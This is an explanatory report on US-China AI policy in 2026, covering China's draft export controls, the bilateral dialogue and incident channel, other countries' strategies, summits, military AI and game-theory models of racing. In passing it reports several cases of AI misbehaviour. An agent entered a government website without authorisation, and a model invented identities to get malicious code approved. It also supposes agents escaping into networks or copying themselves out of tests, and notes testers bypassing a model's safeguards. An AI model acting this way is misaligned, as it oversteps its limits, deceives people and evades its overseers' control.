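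Others think Beijing's direction is clearer. Tan argues that limits on the best models would be "the logical extension of a strategy years in the making", since Xi has long treated AI as a strategic resource. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of a tiered system, much like the one the legal experts proposed, in which the state supports most open models and restricts a few. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models become nearly as dangerous as Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and decide they are too risky to release.

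These readings conflict less than they seem to. A government can decide to sort models into levels long before it decides which models belong at the top, and Webster calls the second decision unsettled. Tan's claim of continuity explains why Beijing wants control, but it doesn't establish whether a company may publish its next model.

Events over the summer, at least, support Webster's view. On 27 July Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule. Ten days earlier, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly. In August China's internet regulator published a plan for 2026 to 2030 that offered to help Chinese AI companies compete abroad and warned them about behaving badly there, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

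### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an American translation of an earlier version, lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export at all, and restricted ones, which they may export subject to conditions. The catalogue already covered some AI. In 2020 officials added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app.

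The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) groups the new AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It also adds 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine. Of the 40 new entries in all, 14 are prohibited and 26 are restricted.

The ministry explained the draft in a Q&A that the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) published in full. The prohibited AI entries include technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it, while the use of AI to help find software weaknesses is only restricted. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists two more proposed bans. One covers the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and the other agents built for defence, core government work or critical information systems.

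For restricted technology, the ministry's main test is whether the technology itself moves out of China. A foreign user who types questions into a Chinese model's website gets answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. A foreign bank that installs the model on its own machines has the weights. The ministry therefore treats the various ways of going abroad differently:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
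|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use it) | Outside the controls |
| Puts a small version of a restricted model on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Exports technology it has already made public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases new restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar simplified treatment |
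| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Exports prohibited technology | Banned |

The ministry says that companies using the automatic licence can export almost as soon as they apply. It offers the same treatment to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made abroad or do joint research with foreign resources. These concessions suit an industry that still depends on foreign hardware. People in the industry told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and Chinese developers still trained their best models largely on foreign chips, through partners outside China.

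The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. Officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, but the draft does not restrict online access and makes open release easy. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, and they may have persuaded it to drop the tougher ideas. Reuters' sources may also have described options the ministry never seriously intended to adopt.

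The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. There is some truth in this, since the ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and added battery technologies in 2025. But officials had spent the summer discussing how to keep advanced AI from leaving China. A Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), describes the proposal as a move to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

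The ministry also cites safety, saying it wants to keep cyberattack tools away from criminals and hostile groups. The ban on malicious-code technology fits that aim. The lenient treatment of open-source releases fits it less well, since attackers can download published weights. The draft seems better designed to stop foreign companies from privately acquiring valuable Chinese technology than to stop dangerous models from spreading.

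How strict the controls are will depend partly on how officials interpret the entry on malicious code. The best general-purpose models can write such code, though they weren't built for it. If officials apply the ban only to specialised tools, nearly all open releases can continue. But if they apply it to any model that is good enough at hacking, a Chinese company could not publish a model like Mythos, and Witzke's prediction would come true through an existing rule. The ministry says most entries have specific technical thresholds, which should leave less room for interpretation.

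### Registration before the final list

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register the export first on the commerce ministry's website, and this includes exports that had begun but were not complete. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licenses Chinese technology for use abroad
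- passes into foreign ownership or control while it holds the technology
- does anything else for which the ministry specifically requires registration.

The third case describes what happened when Meta bought Manus. An exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then tells the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

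Companies must register with the ministry, but the announcement does not require them to wait for its consent. The ministry says it wants to learn what they plan to export and to guard against risks. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. It calls this an "approval", which blurs the difference between registration and permission. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported the news on 22 October, less than a week after the duty began. The quick publicity was probably meant to reassure foreign customers.

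Meanwhile, companies kept publishing weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But if developers now register their open releases in advance, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did, the government gets notice of each one and a chance to object informally. The Chinese form gives officials only a description of the model, while the American framework gives them access to the model itself for up to 30 days.

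The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December 2026. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the 23 AI technologies but do not need a licence under the new entries.

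## What have the United States and China agreed on, and what have they left out?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have no agreement on chips, export controls or how far either country may develop the technology. Some of the reported agreements are known only from one government's account.

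### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). The newsletter Geopolitechs analysed China's account of the talks and found very limited consensus and no agreement.

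The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw them mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used talks on climate change. The Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that a Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round. No second round followed, and the channel ended with the change of president in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's end mainly to how the Americans had staffed it.

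In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this. Asia Society, writing ahead of the renewed talks in 2026, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The United States gave up little by agreeing, since it had already declared a similar policy in 2022. The agreement also covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow a president to order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

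### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had also agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The short statement gave no date or agenda. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced after the summit.

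### Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the discussion, China's commerce ministry said. It was the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, but not the first overall, despite the title of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

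Tariff negotiators had therefore taken over the AI talks from diplomats and security staff. Bessent and He meet often, so AI is more likely to stay on the agenda than it was after Geneva. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Both governments published the results of the state visit after it ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's text.

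| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

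The American and Chinese passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated them together. The clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

The gaps that both passages share matter more. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but neither published passage includes that condition.

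China's list of results also included a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries would conclude "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. The memorandum concerns military crises in general, though it could matter if a faulty AI system caused one.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not present either remark as an agreement on AI.

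Bessent was much more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they did, the new understanding would go well beyond the one reached in Lima, because it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

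Bessent's description of what Trump and Xi agreed remains an American account. China's published version does not confirm it or mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have been describing a private agreement that China preferred not to publish, or he may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a military commitment.

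His wording is loose, too. He spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major military actions". A drone that chooses which truck to hit makes a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major action. The word "involved" is even weaker. American planners using the Maven system in Iran were involved, though they picked a target about every minute and a half. An agreement that accepts this level of involvement would hardly change how either army fights.

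### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate meeting in November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due.

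Neither Xinhua, in its account of Shenzhen, nor Bessent, in his interview afterwards, mentioned a session of the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly. Neither government had announced any results by early December.

The incident channel looks no further along. Both governments agreed in September to establish it, but neither has since announced that it is open. EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

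### What an incident channel needs

A channel for warnings about AI works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and China declined. Both sides therefore need named officials, with deputies for nights and holidays, who are authorised to pass a warning upwards without first asking whether relations are good enough. These officials also need to know enough about AI to understand the warning.

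Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. The paper concludes that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. But a government can easily cut a safety channel to show displeasure, even though both sides need it most when relations are bad. China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024.

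The two sides also have to agree on what to report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions two cases from 2026 that show how hard this is. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither system was reported to have affected China. Washington could reasonably say that it has no need to tell Beijing about such cases, and Beijing could reasonably answer that the next such agent might get into a Chinese website. Open-weight models make agreement harder still. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the developer in China may not know, so it isn't obvious who should warn whom.

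Some people close to the Chinese side want detailed rules. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that the two countries must first define a "major risk", then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November.

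Even a good definition is useless if neither government wants to report. By sending a warning, a government reveals to its rival that a model exists, what it can do and how its developer lost control of it. The warning may also embarrass a company that the government is counting on to win customers abroad. The best reason to send one anyway is to avoid being misunderstood. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) warns that one country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American AI agent has escaped into a Chinese power company's network, Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing quickly that nobody sent it there.

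That reason disappears when the incident stays inside a laboratory. If a developer catches a model trying to copy itself out of a test, a warning would be especially useful to the other country, whose developers may be about to train something similar. But the developer's government has little reason to pass the warning on, because its rival would never otherwise find out. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that have already crossed a border, and to share little about near misses. They may not even know about the near misses, because companies see them first.

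### What stayed outside

Chips and export controls are the largest omission. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. The American rule on remote chip use took effect the day the leaders met. Bessent told CNBC the next day that "proper chip restrictions" were in place, and insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

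Bessent can keep the two subjects apart partly because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. He had voiced disagreements over those rules with the department's head, Howard Lutnick, though he played the disagreements down after Shenzhen. The agreed texts also omit China's October draft of new export controls and a supply-chain agreement on AI that the United States signed with nine countries shortly before the summit. Asked about the supply-chain agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles".

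The two governments have not agreed to limit development either. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. When leaders of American AI companies called for stricter regulation that month, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each side suspected that a slowdown was a trick by the other, which makes one harder to negotiate.

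Analysts disagree about how much the talks should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI somewhat and America's modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and the theft of models. Brookings, an American think tank, considers both proposals too ambitious for the next phase. Its caution seems justified, since the governments have yet to say publicly what counts as an incident.

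The two countries openly disagree about global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed worldwide regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China said in the same week that it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua. The bilateral talks suit Washington partly because they involve no other countries, whereas China, in its account of the November agenda, hoped to give more countries a voice.

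### Why these subjects?

*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, a 2025 paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how each of five security problems that AGI could create would affect relations between the two countries. The agreements so far address some of these problems much more than others.

The first is a sudden decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's nuclear forces. A country that thought it was close to having one would want to finish it first and keep it secret. The Lima statement and Bessent's claim come closest to addressing this problem, but they concern who decides to use a weapon and leave both countries free to develop it.

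AI could also shift power more slowly, by making one country's economy and armed forces much stronger than the other's. One side's relative gain is the other's loss, so the two countries have few shared interests in this area. Chips are part of this competition, which helps explain why the talks did not cover them.

Neither government's September text contains a specific measure to keep non-experts from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, although this ought to be the easiest subject to agree on. Neither government gains if a small group uses AI to make a dangerous virus, and Tsinghua CISS sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opening for early cooperation. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could guard together against malicious use. Both countries may face the danger, but measures against it would affect them differently. Limits on open-weight models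 would fall mainly on Chinese companies, which publish most of the best ones. American testers could not explain exactly what makes a model dangerous without helping someone to build a dangerous one.

The incident channel deals most directly with AI that acts on its own. An agent that has escaped its developer's control could damage either country, and a promise to warn the other country requires almost nothing of a government until it has an incident to report.

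The last problem RAND identifies is instability, the risk that the rush towards AGI could itself cause a crisis or a war. A hotline and the planned military memorandum would help if one country mistook an accident for an attack, but not if a government correctly believed it was falling behind. The chip rule gives China more reason to fear falling behind.

Shared danger therefore explains only part of the choice. The sacrifice required seems to explain more, because the two governments have so far agreed only on measures that take no capability away from either. Biological misuse is the best test of this, since it plainly endangers both countries but the remedies would require large sacrifices. They have agreed on no specific measure there, which fits this explanation, though only ten weeks had passed since the state visit and the negotiators may not have got to it yet.

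## What do other countries do?

Countries other than the United States and China own little of the hardware that advanced AI needs. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI gave the US and Chinese figures in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

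Other governments can align with the United States or China, deal with both, build their own AI capacity or work for shared rules. Most do several of these at once. J.P. Singh of George Mason University and his team compared more than 70 national AI strategies. They found that many resemble those of neighbours or partners, while the American and Chinese strategies are unlike any other country's. Singh describes the work in Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*.

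### Aligning, balancing, building and regulating

Britain has aligned itself with the United States, most visibly by testing American models. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute announced that his team had bypassed its safeguards within a few hours (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Britain learns what the best models can do without training one, and the developer gets a skilled outside test. This cooperation involves some secrecy, because testers can't publish a working attack. Britain also uses AI-friendly policies to compete for foreign talent and money, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025).

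Three days later, Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5, including Britain's, despite Britain's alignment with the United States. SiliconANGLE could not determine whether the British finding had contributed to the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department.

In 2025, GIGA listed Kazakhstan among the Central Asian states aligned with Chinese, Russian and Western AI interests at the same time. In June 2026, Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The group's founding declaration is non-binding, so Kazakhstan gave up little by joining. It cooperates with all sides but is also mildly competitive, since it is setting up a regional AI centre. The Gulf states take a similar approach with far more money. The United Arab Emirates hosts American-backed data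 centres, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). GIGA also found that governments across the Middle East and North Africa were deepening their technology ties with China.

Countries that deal with both the United States and China can face restrictions. GIGA called Singapore a preferred base for Chinese AI start-ups trying to get round American sanctions. In November 2026 the United States began to require chip licences for five countries, including Singapore.

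India puts more weight on building at home. Many governments now speak of *AI sovereignty*, meaning control over the AI their country depends on. Späth thinks complete sovereignty is implausible for any state except the United States and China, however much it spends, because one or two suppliers dominate several layers of the technology. He thinks other states can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". India's programme fits that view. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), India builds on its existing digital public services and works across the country's 22 languages, and doesn't try to replace every foreign component. India competes for a place among the leading AI countries, but it also cooperates by training officials and setting up AI knowledge hubs in South and Southeast Asia.

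France's experience shows why India's restraint makes sense. In The Daily Upside's *AI started a new storm in geopolitics*, one expert said that an earlier French attempt at a national cloud service failed because it could not match the large American companies' economies of scale.

The European Union has relied most on rules. Its AI Act of 2024 places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and it also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe. The act is cooperative in that the EU wants others to share its limits, and its transparency rules push developers to be less secretive. But the EU has become more competitive. In 2026 it postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. It also presented a "tech sovereignty" package on 3 June to develop alternatives to American technology, according to *Trump's AI kill switch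 rankles G7 summit*.

### What the June withdrawal did abroad

The Trump administration has tried to sell American AI to countries that want sovereignty. Its American AI Exports Program offers foreign governments chips, cloud services and models for building "sovereign" systems that keep sensitive data inside their borders. Governments that accept control their data but still depend on American suppliers. Omaar (2025), in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, observed that the offer looks paradoxical, because sovereignty usually means avoiding dependence on foreign technology. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, described it as sovereignty on Washington's terms.

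In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a few trusted organisations, all American, Chatham House reported. Some American defenders could therefore use the model again before European ones, who faced the same kinds of attack.

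The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". He and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, worried that the United States could cut off their countries' access to American AI at any time, and Macron warned that this would hurt the American companies too, according to *World leaders want American AI*, a TechCrunch report. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Axios that "the strategy behind the AI Export Program is no longer relevant" to American decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

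The G7 discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the best models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase other countries' fears of falling behind. It would also leave Washington to decide who counts as trusted.

Some European governments were already moving away from American suppliers. Germany's armed forces said they would stop using Palantir's AI tools, and its domestic intelligence agency was reportedly adopting software from ChapsVision, a much smaller French company. The order cannot have caused the EU's sovereignty package, which came nine days earlier, but it surely helped the package's supporters.

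The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while the ban was still in force. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion in which participants said that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. They were asking the government that had just cut them off, which suggests that they saw no good substitute.

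Chinese open-weight models are the closest thing to a secure alternative to American AI, because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. A domestic data centre doesn't offer that protection if it runs a closed American model. The same participants said several firms were switching to Chinese models or mixing them with American ones. In poorer countries, price may matter more than security of supply. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese systems could become the default there, and noted that DeepSeek's app had topped the download charts in 140 markets. However, downloads of a free app are weak evidence of dependence. A government that adopts Chinese models also still relies on China for new versions, and usually on American chips to run them.

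### Four AI summits

A series of international summits that began in Britain shows how governments' positions have changed:

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries | No | Yes | No |
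| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley summit was a small meeting about the dangers of AI, and its declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit, the new American administration had lost interest in that subject. Vice President J.D. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and the American side stressed economic growth and national security. Britain, which had started the series, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two countries' reasons partly differed, though many observers saw Britain as following Washington.

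A year later both signed in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States still "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI, so the text must have changed more than the policy. The official *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary, and the signatories only "take note of" several of them. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to non-binding cooperation. That is possible, but Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed the same declaration, which indicates that it required little of its signatories.

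The summits' subject had also changed. India, the first host from the Global South, wanted to spread AI's benefits, and many of the countries attending were more worried about being excluded from AI than about AI itself. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported hopes that the meeting would help *middle powers*, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry, shape the technology. These countries left with large investments but few firm commitments. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

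### The United Nations

The United States has been much less accommodating at the United Nations. In 2025, the General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research and cannot make rules. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

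The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Inquirer noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries develop their own AI capacity, while Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements.

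The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part despite its earlier objection, but it sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. In written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This priority helps explain why safety rules make slow progress at the UN, since most member states have no frontier developer to regulate and would like to have one.

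The panel's leaders, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Military AI

Support for shared principles on military AI has fallen since 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, and neither the United States nor China signed. The *A Coruña Declaration*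 (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France and Ukraine.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of joint statements, and that others disliked endorsing policies more concrete than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each feared limiting itself while its adversaries did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by a Beijing Daily reporter, who attributed the American refusal to sign binding rules to several strategic considerations. However, the declaration was not binding, and China had also refused to sign it.

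An expert commission set up for the summits had proposed a treaty to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, but the A Coruña text did not include the proposal. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. A year earlier in Lima, the United States and China had affirmed to each other that humans should control those decisions. They seem more willing to affirm this principle to each other than to let countries without nuclear weapons write the rules.

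Very little reliable information about Russia's military AI is public, so outsiders cannot measure how far its forces have got. GIGA says that sanctions have left Russia short of computing power and that it has looked for partners abroad. President Vladimir Putin announced an AI alliance among the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2024, and the state-owned Sberbank has financed joint research with China. Brekelmans, however, said that Russia was "moving very fast". He and GIGA may both be right, since software that guides a drone needs far less compute than a frontier model. Russia appears cooperative towards China, competitive towards the West and secretive about its weapons.

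More has come out about Israel, largely through journalists. Drawing on their investigations, Späth describes two systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Gospel picked out buildings and military infrastructure, and Lavender flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. With these systems, the army could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas it had previously generated about 50 a year. The figures don't show how often the systems were wrong, and outsiders would need the army's own records to find out. Israel is competitive and secretive about military AI, though it endorsed the New Delhi declaration on civilian AI.

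Neither Russia nor Israel appears on Spain's list of signatories. Signing the declaration would not have forced either country to reveal much, because it asks states to share information on how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security".

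## When is it in a country's interest to race, and when to hold back?

Racing is in a country's interest when finishing first is very valuable and a shared catastrophe looks unlikely. As the danger grows, holding back becomes the better choice, though often only if the rival holds back too. Researchers use game theory to debate which of these situations the United States and China are in. A game-theory model gives each country a few choices and assigns every combination of choices a *payoff*, a number for how good the result is. Researchers make these numbers up, so usually only their order matters.

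### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The Dutch defence minister was referring to the best-known of these games when he said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the version that supporters of racing have in mind. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
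| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Both racing is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An unenforced promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

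Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* instead:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their paper prints the numbers in the two mixed cells the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradict their text.)

If a country expects its rival to hold back, it does better by holding back too, for a payoff of 10 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when q is greater than 1/9, so with these payoffs a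 country needs very little trust in its rival to justify restraint.

That result depends on the 10, which Katzke and Futerman justify using the same assumption that people make when they argue for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If people lost control of the system, it would be stronger than any army that tried to stop it. Even if it obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

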